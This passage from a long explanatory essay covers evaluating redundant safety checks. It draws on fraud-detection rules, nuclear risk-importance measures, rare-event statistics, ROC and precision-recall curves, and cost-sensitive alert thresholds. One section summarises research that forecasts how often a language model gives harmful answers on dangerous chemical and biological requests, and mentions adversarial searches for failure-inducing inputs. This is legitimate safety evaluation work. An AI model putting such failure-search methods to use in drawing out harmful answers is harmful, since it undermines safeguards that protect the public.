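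The change is more likely to weaken FoodNet's tracking of whether infections are becoming more or less common, which is one of the programme's main purposes. If a state stops auditing its laboratories for *Listeria* and its count falls, the cause could be safer food or missed reports. The CDC also made it optional to report haemolytic uraemic syndrome in children, a rare and dangerous kidney condition that STEC can cause. The national system still counts those cases but does not collect information on what caused them.

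## Checks that back each other up look useless one at a time

The CDC could make *Listeria* reporting optional in FoodNet partly because other systems also track the infection. That argument is sound for a single cut, but the people who run each of the other systems could use it too, and if they all did, nobody would be tracking the infection.

### Two checks for one failure

Suppose the payments firm adds Rule C, which catches the same large attacks as Rule B.

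| Rules switched off | Expected loss from large attacks per year |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| B only | $0 |
| C only | $0 |
| Both | $4 million |

Ablation scores each rule at zero, because removing either one alone loses nothing. The Shapley value, which averages what a part adds across every order in which the parts could be added, gives each rule $2 million, because the first rule added contributes $4 million and the second contributes nothing. Both scores are correct, but neither shows that removing both rules would lose $4 million.

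An analyst who scores every rule once and then deletes the lowest-scoring ones first will delete both B and C, since both score zero. Recalculating the scores after each deletion prevents this, because C's score rises to $4 million once B is gone. The debloating tools CHISEL and Blade do something similar when they rerun the tests after each deletion. Recalculating this often is slow, especially if each new score requires retraining a model.

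Shapley values protect a pair of rules better than a large group. If ten rules all caught the same attacks, each would get $400,000, and a cut-off of $500,000 would delete all ten.

Recalculating importance after each removal still removes the backup. It leaves one rule, and the order of testing determines which one. Losing the backup does no harm if the remaining rule never fails, but real checks do fail, like the gauge that stuck at the Buncefield fuel depot.

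Suppose instead that B and C each miss 10% of attacks, independently of each other. Together they miss 1%, so the expected loss is $40,000 a year. Removing either one raises it to $400,000, so each rule's score is $360,000. Removing both raises the loss by $3.96 million, more than five times the sum of the two scores.

### Two questions about a reactor component

Nuclear engineers have worked on this problem for decades, because a reactor's safety depends on layers of backup. They use a probabilistic risk assessment, which models the events that could start an accident and the combinations of failures that would then lead to reactor core damage. The frequencies of all these combinations add up to the core damage frequency, a common measure of a plant's risk.

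Engineers then score each component in two ways. Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) is the share of current risk that involves the component failing. Risk achievement worth (RAW) is the factor by which risk would rise if the component were absent. If R is the current risk, R₀ the risk if the component never failed, and R₁ the risk without it, then

FV = (R − R₀) / R

RAW = R₁ / R

The two scores can rank components very differently. Vesely and Davis (1985), in *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application*, found that the components most important for reducing risk were not necessarily the ones most important for keeping it low.

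Suppose an invented nuclear plant has a total risk of damage of 0.001 a year, which is far too high for a real reactor but makes the arithmetic easy. One hazard arises 0.1 times a year, and two layers guard against it. The first layer fails one time in 10 and the second one time in 10,000. The hazard therefore causes damage 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 times a year, or 0.1% of the total risk.

| Layer removed | Total risk per year | FV | RAW |
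|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.001009 | 0.001 | 1.009 |
| Second | 0.010999 | 0.001 | about 11 |
| Both | 0.100999 | 0.001 | about 101 |

The layers have the same FV because damage occurs only when both fail. But the plant could lose the first layer and hardly notice, whereas losing the second would make it 11 times as dangerous. For a component that fails with probability p, the scores are related by

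RAW = 1 + FV × (1 − p) / p

If an engineer makes a check ten times more reliable, its FV falls to about a tenth, while its RAW hardly changes as long as other hazards dominate the total. FV is useful for finding components to improve, but anyone who removes the components with the lowest FV will tend to remove the checks that work best.

### The same layer under two sets of thresholds

Plant owners mostly use these scores to decide which components need special treatment, meaning testing, quality control and reporting beyond normal industrial practice. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter to the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), quotes one set of thresholds then in use. A component rated high if it met any of these conditions:

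- FV above 0.005 and RAW above 2
- FV above 0.1
- RAW above 100

The second layer's RAW of 11 is well above 2, but its FV of 0.001 is too low for the first condition, and the layer falls far short of the other two. It therefore does not rate high, although losing it would multiply the plant's risk by 11.

In 2004 the NRC adopted a rule, 10 CFR 50.69, that lets owners relax special treatment for components of low safety significance. NEI, the nuclear industry's trade association, published a method for rating components under the rule in 2005, and the NRC accepted it for trial use the following year. A component is now a candidate for the "safety-significant" category if it meets any of these conditions:

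- FV above 0.005, adding up all the ways the component can fail
- RAW above 2
- RAW above 20 for a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components at once

The second layer now qualifies on its RAW alone, because the conditions are joined by "or" instead of "and". The first layer still meets none of the conditions.

A low rating under this rule is much less drastic than pruning. Owners must still inspect and test low-rated components that the plant's original design classed as safety-related, and the NRC says the rule does not allow them to remove these components or let them stop working. Some components not classed as safety-related turn out to be significant and may get more attention than before. Since 2014, owners have applied to use the rule at 73 reactor units, and the NRC has approved 67 of the applications.

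### The committee's three objections

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards first objected that analysts usually score components one at a time, although a decision may affect a whole group. Each component can then look unimportant even when the group is important. In the invented plant, neither layer alone rates high under the thresholds in the letter, but the pair does, with a RAW of about 101.

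Its second objection was that the scores depend on what the risk model covers. A model that leaves out fires, human error or periods when a reactor is shut down will underrate the components that matter in those conditions. Lyons and Vasavada, in *Seismic Probabilistic Risk Assessment of Nuclear Power Plants*, later tested this with NRC models of eight plants. In four of them, some component failures, including failures of batteries, tanks, valves and pumps, met the criteria for high significance only when the calculation included earthquakes. The researchers thought a fuller analysis of ordinary accidents would have caught many of these components anyway, but probably not the ways an earthquake could break them.

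NEI's method even allows owners to leave earthquakes out of the rating if they contribute less than 1% as much risk as accidents that start inside the plant. That figure describes the plant with all its protections in place. Suppose earthquakes contribute 0.9%, but would cause damage 500 times as often without a certain component. Losing it would make the plant's total risk more than five times as high. NEI has a formula that would reveal this:

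combined RAW = 1 + sum over hazards of (RAW for the hazard − 1) × (hazard's share of total risk)

Here it gives about 5.5, well above the threshold of 2. But it only works if somebody has calculated the component's RAW for earthquakes.

Rare combinations of failures can also disappear before scoring, because models contain so many combinations that the software discards the least likely ones. NEI recommends a cut-off 100,000 times below the total core damage frequency, and warns that RAW calculated from the remaining combinations can be too low. If the second layer at the invented plant failed only one time in 10 million, its combination would fall below the cut-off. The layer's RAW would then appear to be 1, although the true figure would still be about 11. This step can remove the evidence that a check matters, just as filters can when they delete rare features before training.

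The scope of these models may soon matter more. The NRC's proposed overhaul of reactor licensing, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let owners use numerical risk results to show that a plant change increases risk no more than minimally.

The committee's third objection was that the thresholds were somewhat arbitrary. Different owners used different numbers, some gave more weight to RAW than to FV, and nobody knew how these choices affected the risk of core damage. The committee would have preferred to calculate each decision's effect on that risk directly, but this was difficult for special treatment because nobody had measured how much the extra testing and paperwork reduced failures.

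### Rating components as a group

The current method addresses the first objection in several ways, including the common-cause condition. In an NEI example, three valves, A, B and C, back each other up. Losing valve A alone multiplies the risk by at most 1.7, which is below the threshold of 2. But a single cause that stops all three from opening multiplies the risk by 54, so all three are candidates for the significant category. Valve A also qualifies on FV, but only because the method adds the FVs of its six failure modes. The largest is 0.004, and the total is about 0.011.

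Another safeguard tests for defence in depth, the principle that safety should never depend on a single barrier. For each safety-related component with a low score, analysts imagine removing it and any identical low-scoring components in the same system, then count what is left. In the table, a "train" is a line of equipment that can do the job by itself, and a "redundant system" has more than one train.

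| How often the event happens | Example | What must remain |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 10 years | Reactor trip (automatic shutdown) | Two redundant systems, or three different trains |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Relief valve stuck open | One redundant system and one more train |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Loss of one direct-current power supply | Two different trains |
| Less than once in 1,000 years | Large leak of reactor coolant | One redundant automatic system |

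At the invented plant, removing either layer leaves only one, which is too few for a hazard that arises every ten years. If the first layer were safety-related, it would rate as significant despite its RAW of 1.009. This test needs only a rough idea of how often the event happens, not an estimate of how often the layers fail.

Analysts also calculate how much total risk would rise if all the low-rated components became less reliable at once, for example three to five times as likely to fail. If it would rise too much, they can lower the FV threshold and rate the components again. This partly answers the third objection, because it ties the thresholds to their effect on total risk.

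However, the calculation is weak evidence about removal. If both layers at the invented plant became five times as likely to fail, total risk would rise by only 2.4%, whereas removing both would multiply it by 101. NEI considers even a fivefold increase extremely unlikely across a whole group, because staff would notice the extra failures and correct them. That is plausible for equipment that staff run or test often.

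An expert panel makes the final decision. It has at least five members, who together must know the plant's operation, design, systems, safety analysis and risk model. The panel can raise a low rating, but it cannot lower a significant rating if it agrees that the analysis treated the component properly. Among other things, members ask whether the emergency procedures rely on the component as the only way to perform a necessary action in an accident. They can answer that without knowing how often such accidents happen.

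The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards thought the panel's judgement mattered more than the choice of score. It wanted panel members to know the method's limits and to see results from other methods. Experts can still disagree, as the Dutch doctors and pharmacists did about which drug alerts to switch off. These panels need only a simple majority to decide.

The NRC also limits the total increase in risk. According to its *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), it chose to permit only small increases, rather than let owners drop every measure not needed for adequate protection, because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging.

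### Choosing whole sets of protections

Top event prevention analysis selects components as a group instead of scoring them one at a time. The "top event" is the disaster, such as core damage. The analysis starts from the minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures that are just sufficient to cause it. Analysts then look for a prevention set, a group of components that would block all of these combinations if they all worked. They also choose the set's level, which is the minimum number of components it must include from every cut set. A level 1 set includes at least one, and a level 2 set at least two.

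A large attack on the payments firm gets through only if rules B and C both miss it, so there is one cut set. At level 1 the firm must keep at least one of the two rules, and at level 2 it must keep both. The method never leads the firm to drop both, and the firm has to decide openly whether it wants a backup.

In *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Case Study*, Blanchard and Youngblood illustrate the difference with a system that supplies compressed air through three parallel lines, with nitrogen as a backup. Using thresholds of 0.005 for FV and 2 for RAW, an analyst would select the nitrogen supply and the air filters but none of the compressors. Each compressor scores low because others can replace it, but the system can't supply compressed air without any compressors. Level 2 prevention sets include at least one compressor.

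They also compared the two approaches on a model of a real reactor, using each to choose which electrical equipment inside the containment building must be able to survive the heat, pressure and humidity of an accident. They sorted the equipment into about 50 groups, then made one selection by FV and another with a prevention set. RAW was no use here because the model already assumed that every group would fail. To test each selection, they assumed that the chosen groups survived and all the others failed.

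| Equipment that survives | Groups | Core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | about 50 | 0.000024 |
| Selected by FV | 13 | 0.00018 |
| Selected with a prevention set | 17 | 0.000025 |

With the FV selection, the total risk was more than seven times as high as with all the equipment working. For one type of accident, a coolant leak in which low-pressure water injection fails, the risk was about 150 times as high. With the prevention set, the total risk rose by less than 10%.

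This is likely because a safety function often needs a whole chain of equipment. Protecting a valve doesn't help if the sensor that should open it fails. A prevention set consists of complete chains, but a list of high-scoring equipment can include only parts of them.

The comparison somewhat favours the prevention set, which protected four more groups. Blanchard and Youngblood acknowledge that a lower FV threshold might be needed. The test was also deliberately harsh, since not all equipment without special treatment would fail in a real accident. Still, an analyst looking only at the FV scores could not have known that the 13 groups were not enough.

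Prevention sets can also show which backups a plant can do without. The set in the study left out the low-pressure injection valves because high-pressure pumps and tanks of stored water could cool the core without them. It kept two groups of water-level sensors on the steam generators, one that starts the backup water pumps automatically and one that lets operators start them by hand if the automatic start fails.

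The method still requires judgement, because it found more than 180,000 prevention sets for this reactor, each with over 400 failures to prevent, and someone had to choose one. It also depends on the same risk model as FV and RAW, so it cannot protect against an accident that the model leaves out. Analysts can at least rerun the model with only the chosen components working, to check for combinations that the software discarded.

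Counting backups is reassuring only if they fail independently. Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024), in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin*, point out that many older reactors have identical lines of backup equipment. These satisfy the requirement that a plant must withstand any single failure, but one design error could disable them all. If A and B stand for the failures of two checks, and X for a cause that disables both, then

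A and B = (A alone and B alone) or X

Suppose rules B and C each miss 1% of attacks for unrelated reasons. Together they would miss one in 10,000. If both rules also read the same data feed, and that feed is down during one attack in 1,000, they would miss about 11 in 10,000. Adding a third rule that uses the same feed would hardly lower that rate.

Attackers can create such shared causes on purpose. Youngblood and colleagues are adapting prevention analysis to cyberattacks on nuclear plants, where nobody can credibly estimate how likely an attack is. An analyst can still count the separate protections an attacker would have to defeat, but the researchers do not yet have a working measure of how hard each one is to defeat.

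## How much evidence shows that a check does nothing

Most of these calculations need an estimate of how often a failure occurs or how often a check misses it. When the failure is rare, that estimate may be based on a period without failures, which is weaker evidence than people tend to think.

### How long a trial has to run

If failures arrive at random, at an average rate of r a year, the chance that none arrives in t years is

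P(no failure) = e^(−rt)

For large attacks on the payments firm, r is 0.5, which gives the 61% chance of a quiet year mentioned earlier. The chance of seeing at least one attack reaches 95% when e^(−0.5t) falls to 0.05, which takes about six years. In general, a 95% chance of seeing a failure requires a trial of about 3/r years, or three times the average gap between failures. If a failure occurs once in 50 years, the trial has to last about 150 years.

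A year without an attack is weak evidence that the attacks have stopped. Suppose a manager thinks it equally likely that the attacks have stopped for good and that they continue at the old rate. A year without an attack is certain if they have stopped and 61% likely if they continue. By Bayes' rule, which shows how far new evidence should change a belief, the manager's estimate that they have stopped should rise from 50% to 62%. Reaching 95% would take six such years in a row.

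Switching B off does not speed this up, because the firm learns as much about the rate of attacks with the rule on. B's log records the attacks it catches, and the firm hears about any others from the losses. During a trial without the rule, every attack costs $8 million. Such a trial could reveal whether something else at the firm would have stopped an attack, which the firm cannot learn from the log, but only if an attack comes. Thieves may also attack more often if they find out that the rule is off, which would change the rate the trial is supposed to measure.

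### The rule of three

Often nobody knows the rate in advance, and the quiet period is the only evidence about it. If each of n independent cases has a chance p of failing, the chance that none fails is (1−p)^n. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with n quiet cases is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1−p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1−p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The earlier figure of 7% for the 43 overrides in intensive care comes from this rule.

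Under this bound, a short clean record proves little. Microsoft's THEO system can start skipping a test after 50 runs, but even if all 50 are clean, they rule out only defect rates above about 6%. The break-even point in the earlier example was one defect in 15,000 runs, and showing that a test finds defects less often than that would take about 45,000 clean runs.

After t years without a failure, the bound is 3/t failures a year. One quiet year at the payments firm therefore cannot rule out three attacks a year, which is six times the true rate and would cost $24 million. B costs about $10,000 a year to run, so it pays for itself if an attack comes more than once in 800 years. The firm would need 2,400 quiet years to show, from that record alone, that attacks are rarer than that.

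If 2,400 similar firms pool their records, they need only one year of data. But the rule of three only works if the cases are independent and have the same failure rate. If one gang carries out most of the attacks and happens to be inactive that year, all 2,400 firms will see fewer attacks for the same reason.

### Precision at different base rates

A check that does fire may still look useless because its precision is low. Rearranging the earlier formula for precision separates what the check contributes from what the rarity of the failure contributes. If p is the base rate, then

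real firings / false firings = p/(1−p) × sensitivity/false-alarm rate

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more likely the check is to fire on a real failure than on a harmless case. It is about 200 for Rule A and 5,000 for Rule B. The table shows how each rule's precision would change with the base rate if its likelihood ratio stayed the same.

| Base rate of the failure | Precision of Rule A | Precision of Rule B |
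|---|---|---|
| 1 in 400 (small frauds) | 33% | 93% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 4% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 1 in 2 million (large attacks) | 0.01% | 0.25% |

B is the better detector in every row. It has the lower precision at the firm only because the firm uses it on a failure 5,000 times as rare.

Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, applies the same formula to the tools that American courts use to assess defendants before trial. Typically, 2% to 5% of released defendants are rearrested for a violent felony before their trial. At a base rate of 3%, a "high risk" label would need a likelihood ratio of at least 32 to be right half the time, and published studies suggest that current tools reach two to six. Rescaling a tool's scores to match observed frequencies does not help, because the defendants stay in the same order. Many evaluations report how well the tools predict any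 new arrest, which is much more common than arrest for a violent felony, so the tools look more useful for predicting violence than they are.

Pollanen concludes that such labels may not justify detaining individuals. This is compatible with keeping Rule B because the harm from a false alarm is so different. Reviewers find about one attack in every 400 of B's alerts, and reviewing that many costs $20,000, whereas a court that acts on a false alarm may jail someone who would have done no harm.

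The likelihood ratio can also differ between groups. In a simplified model, Pollanen shows that if the police record more "risk factors" among harmless people in one neighbourhood, a tool that counts those factors raises more false alarms there. Its precision is therefore lower, even if the rate of violence is the same as elsewhere. So an analyst should measure a check's false-alarm rate on the cases it will be used on before attributing its low precision to the base rate.

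### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Many detectors score each case and raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more failures but also causes more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. Janitza and colleagues used the area under this curve (AUC) to score features. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, which is another name for sensitivity.

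Researchers disagree about which curve suits rare failures. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argued that when harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones, readers of ROC plots may misjudge what a low false-alarm rate means. A rate of 1% looks small on the plot but produces 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless cases.

*Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (Imani, Joudaki and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case with data on card fraud. The test set had 85,443 transactions, of which 148 were fraudulent. The table compares a rule that never flags anything with two versions of a simple statistical model. Both versions used the same threshold, but one was trained on data with many artificial frauds added.

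| | Never flags | Model, original data | Model, artificial frauds added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 0 | 92 | 132 |
| False alarms | 0 | 15 | 6,595 |
| Accuracy | 99.83% | 99.92% | 92.26% |
| Precision | – | 86% | 2% |
| Area under ROC curve | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.968 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | 0.002 | 0.708 | 0.711 |

Accuracy is the least useful of these measures, since flagging no transactions scores within a tenth of a point of the best model. The ROC area rises slightly even though false alarms increase more than 400-fold, and Imani and colleagues treat this as evidence against using that measure. But the precision-recall area, which they write penalises such models, barely changes either. Both areas depend only on how a model ranks the transactions, and both versions ranked them about equally well. The added frauds seem to have raised scores in general, so many more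 harmless transactions crossed the threshold. A higher threshold would probably have removed most of the false alarms.

Imani and colleagues recommend two other measures that do depend on the threshold. The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between a detector's decisions and the truth, and the F2 score combines precision with sensitivity, giving more weight to sensitivity. Both fall steeply for the version with 6,595 false alarms, but they also fall with the base rate. If each rule at the payments firm is judged on its own kind of fraud, A has a correlation of 0.51 and an F2 score of 0.63, while B has a correlation of 0.05 and an F2 score of 0.01, so a firm that followed this advice would still drop B.

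The two areas rank the rules in opposite orders. A's ROC area is 0.90 and B's is 0.9999, but A's precision-recall area is about 0.27 and B's is 0.0025. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, explain why this can happen. They simulated detectors of fixed quality on 10,000 cases and varied only the share of cases that were positive. The ROC area stayed the same, while the precision-recall area changed drastically. At one threshold, the same detector had a precision of 0.87 with one positive case for every nine negatives, and 0.39 with one for every 99. A precision-recall area therefore describes a detector on one dataset, and it is unfair to use it to compare two detectors if the failures they look for differ in frequency.

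McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, found 424 papers claiming that the precision-recall area is better for rare outcomes, 167 of which cited no source. They proved that correcting any mistake in the ranking of neighbouring cases raises the ROC area by the same amount. The precision-recall area rises more when the corrected mistake is among the highest-scoring cases, which tend to come from groups in which positives are common.

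McDermott and colleagues then simulated improving a model for two groups, with positive rates of 5% and 1%. When they chose each change by the ROC area, results improved for both groups. When they chose by the precision-recall area, the group with more positives gained more, and in the more realistic version of the experiment the other group's results got worse. On real data, the effect was mixed where the groups had similar rates and clearer where the rates differed more. A team that picks fraud models by their precision-recall area could likewise favour the parts of its business where fraud is common. The researchers recommend the ROC area when misses are costly, and the precision-recall area when false alarms are the bigger problem and fairness between groups is not a concern.

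The ROC area has a weakness too, because it includes thresholds nobody would use. The payments firm reviews about 6,200 alerts a year, or 0.6% of payments, and nearly all of the area covers higher false-alarm rates. Richardson and colleagues suggest measuring only the area below a chosen false-alarm rate. Their example is 10%, which at the firm would mean 100,000 false alarms a year. *Beyond Churn* (2026), a study of clients who withdraw money from a bank, instead measures how many of the real cases appear among the highest-scoring 1% or 5% of clients, because staff can review no more than that. This is a sensible way to plan the work, but more common failures can still crowd a rare one out of that group.

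In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) see no reason to call the area under the ROC curve misleading, but they say that no value of it can show that a model is useful. They would report it with a measure that accounts for the consequences of misses and false alarms.

A check with a fixed threshold doesn't need a curve. Its sensitivity and false-alarm rate, measured separately for each type of failure, are enough to calculate its precision at any base rate. Pooled results would hide the loss of B, just as a single "fraud" label hid its importance. But separate results require someone to define the types in advance, and each type may have very few cases. If a check caught all ten known failures of one type, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 74%.

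### Injected failures and proof tests

The quickest way to get more failures is to create them. Suppose the payments firm sends 300 fake attacks through Rule B, instead of waiting around 600 years for 300 real ones, and Rule B catches them all. By the rule of three, Rule B then misses at most about 1% of attacks like these.

A single fake attack is enough to show that B has not stopped working altogether, if the firm repeats the test regularly. If B breaks without anyone noticing once every ten years on average, and each test leads to a repair when needed, then

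share of time broken ≈ fault rate × interval between tests / 2

With yearly tests, B would be broken about 5% of the time, and with monthly tests about 0.4%. Without any tests, it would have a 63% chance of being broken after ten years.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the injected failures may not resemble real ones. The person who writes the fake attacks often has the same idea of an attack as the person who wrote the rule. If one real attack in five takes a form neither of them thought of, and B misses all of those, its true sensitivity is at most 80%, no matter how many fake attacks it catches. More tests of the same kind narrow the statistical margin but don't reduce this error.

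Simulated data have the same problem. Shyalika and colleagues note that such data can help predict events that have not happened yet, but that developers typically generate the data from known models and distributions. Passing on such data shows that a check can handle what the developers already understood.

Another approach is to search for inputs that make a system fail, without deciding beforehand what they should look like. This can turn up failures that the designers did not expect. But according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the search may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, or it may cover the wrong inputs and miss the failures that matter.

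The firm can make its fake attacks more realistic by copying attacks on other firms and by asking people who have not seen the rule to invent new ones. It should also test everything that must happen after an alarm. The FAA's equipment at Guam was in place in 1999, but the audible alert did not reach the tower. Similarly, B's alert has no effect if a reviewer dismisses it. Reviewers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so the firm should not announce the test.

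None of this measures how often real attacks happen. If B catches every fake attack, the firm knows the rule works, but real attacks of that kind might have stopped years ago.

### Samples that keep every rare case

When a data set is very large, analysts may fit their models to a sample, but a plain random sample may leave out the rare cases they most need. Dong, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rare-Feature-Adaptive Subsampling for Big Data Regression*, give the example of 100,000 records, of which one in 1,000 has a certain feature. A random sample of 1,000 records would contain one record with the feature on average. At least 36% of such samples would contain none, so the analyst could not use them to estimate the feature's effect.

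One solution is to keep all 100 or so records that have the feature and draw the other 900 at random from the remaining 99,900. Each of those 900 then stands for 111 records, so the analyst gives it a weight of 111 in the calculation. In general,

weight = 1 / chance of being in the sample

Without the weights, the feature would seem to occur in 10% of cases instead of 0.1%. Dong and colleagues proved that the error in a rare feature's estimated effect shrinks with the square root of the number of sampled records that have it. Raising that number from one to 100 should therefore cut the error roughly tenfold.

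Keeping every rare record can fill the whole sample when many features are rare, and it requires the analyst to decide beforehand which features count as rare. Dong and colleagues therefore also propose designs without a fixed list, in which a record's chance of selection rises as its features become rarer.

The method saves computing time but adds no evidence. If the full data contain only two large attacks, a sample can contain at most two. A sample with every payment that B flagged could still leave out an attack that B missed, so the firm should keep all known attacks as well as all alerts. Dong and colleagues include designs that protect rare outcomes and rare features together.

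### Running a disabled check silently

If a check's false alarms are a burden on staff, a firm can leave the check running but send its alerts only to a log. This measures false alarms quickly, because B raises about 17 a month. A few months of logs would show whether a change to the rule had halved them. The firm could also log the alerts from a proposed replacement while B stays on, and compare the two on the same payments.

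However, silent running does not shorten the wait for a rare failure or prevent losses in the meantime. If B ran only in the log, the firm's expected loss would still be $4 million a year. The log might show after an attack that B would have caught it, but the firm would already have lost the money.

An unread log also does not record which alerts were right. For failures that nobody reports, such as money laundering, someone has to investigate a sample of the logged alerts, as banks do when they test below their thresholds. Even then, the log cannot show how people would have responded to an alert they never saw, and the simulation for flight 801 had the same limit.

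The log from silent running gives the false-alarm rate, and the injected fake attacks give an estimate of sensitivity. Records from many firms can supply the base rate. With these three figures, the payments firm could calculate B's precision within months.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Some rare failures have measurable warning signs, from which it may be possible to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues tried this with language models, which may be tested on only hundreds or thousands of queries and then answer billions in use. A model that answers a dangerous request safely might give a harmful answer if asked again, so the researchers measured the probability of a harmful answer to each test query, even when it was far below 1%.

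They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one in 10⁶ chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10⁴ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. They assumed that it shrinks by the same proportion with every further tenfold increase in queries. It would fall to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, so the worst query in 100,000 would have about a one in 60 chance. In practice, they fit this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

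Most of their experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The forecasts were too low, the more dangerous kind of error, 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the probabilities, was too low 72% of the time.

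The researchers also forecast how often a query would exceed a given level of risk when no test query had done so. These forecasts were rough, off by a factor of six or seven on average. But without such a forecast, a developer who saw no harmful answers in 1,000 queries would know only that the rate was probably below 0.3%.

In these experiments, the test queries and the later ones came from the same source, but real users may ask different things, and an attacker may change tactics after each refusal. The experiments also extended to at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the test used, far fewer than the billions in actual use. Because each forecast depends on only ten queries, a different random sample could change it considerably.

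The method needs a quantity that rises before the failure, and many checks do not have one. Rule B's record, for example, contains only whole attacks and quiet periods. The level of petrol in a tank is more suitable, because an operator could extrapolate from the highest level in each delivery to the chance of an overflow. But the estimate would cover only ordinary variation between deliveries. At Buncefield the gauge stuck, and readings taken while it was working would have given no sign that it was going to stick.

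## Weighting failures by their severity

A firm may know how often attacks come and how many of them a rule catches, but it cannot decide whether the rule is worth keeping until it puts a price on an attack. It should then keep the check if

failures caught × loss per failure > false alarms × cost per false alarm + upkeep

Upkeep covers all other costs of running the check, including the review of genuine alerts. Both of the payments firm's rules pass. Rule B prevents $4 million in losses a year at a cost of about $10,000, and Rule A prevents $1 million at a cost of $300,000.

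The left side should include only failures that nothing else would have caught. Removing another check can change that number, as with Rules B and C or reactor components scored by FV and RAW, so the firm has to repeat the comparison after every removal.

### The alert threshold

Severity also determines how suspicious a case must be before it deserves an alarm. Suppose a detector estimates a probability p that a case is a failure. If a miss costs C_FN and a false alarm costs C_FP, staying silent costs p × C_FN on average, and raising an alarm costs (1 − p) × C_FP. The alarm is cheaper when

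p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold from the expected losses of the two choices. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 9%, the figure that *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) uses for computer security alerts. A bank can therefore be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

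The costs of a false alarm and a miss must be measured from the same baseline. The payments firm spends $50 on a review whether or not the alert is genuine, so missing a $500 fraud costs only $450 more than catching it. An alert for a small fraud is therefore worth reviewing if its chance of being genuine is above 50 / (50 + 450), or 10%. For an $8 million attack, the threshold is one in 160,000. A's alerts are genuine 33% of the time, about three times the threshold for small frauds, while B's are genuine one time in 400, which is 400 times the threshold for the attack.

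Elkan found that a published data set on German bank loans measured costs from inconsistent baselines. Its cost table assigned 1 to refusing a good customer, 5 to lending to a bad one, and 0 to a correct decision. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether the customer is good or bad. The 1 is the profit lost compared with making the loan, while the 5 is measured against not making it. A manager could make a similar mistake by counting the loss that a check prevents twice, once as a benefit of keeping the check and again as a harm of removing it.

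*ERP-RiskBench* (2026) notes that the threshold works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 10% of the cases rated at 10% are failures. A few hundred cases are enough to test a rating of 10%. To test a rating of one in 160,000, the firm would need about half a million payments with that rating to expect even three attacks.

### Training and pruning with costs

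Cost-sensitive learning builds the unequal costs of errors into a model, for example by reweighting the training cases. Standard methods aim for a threshold of 50%, so if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst can give each harmless case a tenth of its usual weight. Elkan proved a general formula for these weights but argued that they barely change what standard decision-tree and Bayesian methods learn. He recommended training on the data as they are, then applying the costs to the model's probabilities.

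When all classes but one are rare, C4.5, a widely used program for building decision trees, often prunes the whole tree to a single point that puts every case in the common class. Elkan calls such a tree useless if missing a rare case is a serious error, and advises against pruning a tree that has to estimate probabilities. If the severity of each error is fixed, the analyst can label each end point with the decision expected to do less damage, and merge a branch only when all its end points have the same label. This makes the tree smaller without changing any decision. For example, an end point where 2% of cases are failures gets the label "harmless" if both errors are equally severe, but "alarm" if a miss is 100 times as severe as a false alarm. It could merge with neighbours labelled "harmless" only in the first case.

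Recent work on card fraud supports applying costs after training. Wu (2026), in *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection*, tested several methods on 118,108 real online payments, of which 4,064 were fraudulent. In the table, each method flags the 1% of payments it ranks highest, so even a perfect method would catch only 29% of the frauds by number. Average precision summarises the precision-recall curve and ignores payment amounts.

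| Method | Fraudulent dollars caught | Flagged dollars that were fraudulent | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weights | 18.8% | 89% | 0.548 |
| Equal extra weight for every fraud | 15.5% | 89% | 0.513 |
| Same total weight, more of it for larger frauds | 18.0% | 89% | 0.514 |
| Each fraud weighted by its amount | 24.2% | 68% | 0.444 |
| No weights, but alerts ranked by score × amount | 38.4% | 33% | 0.307 |

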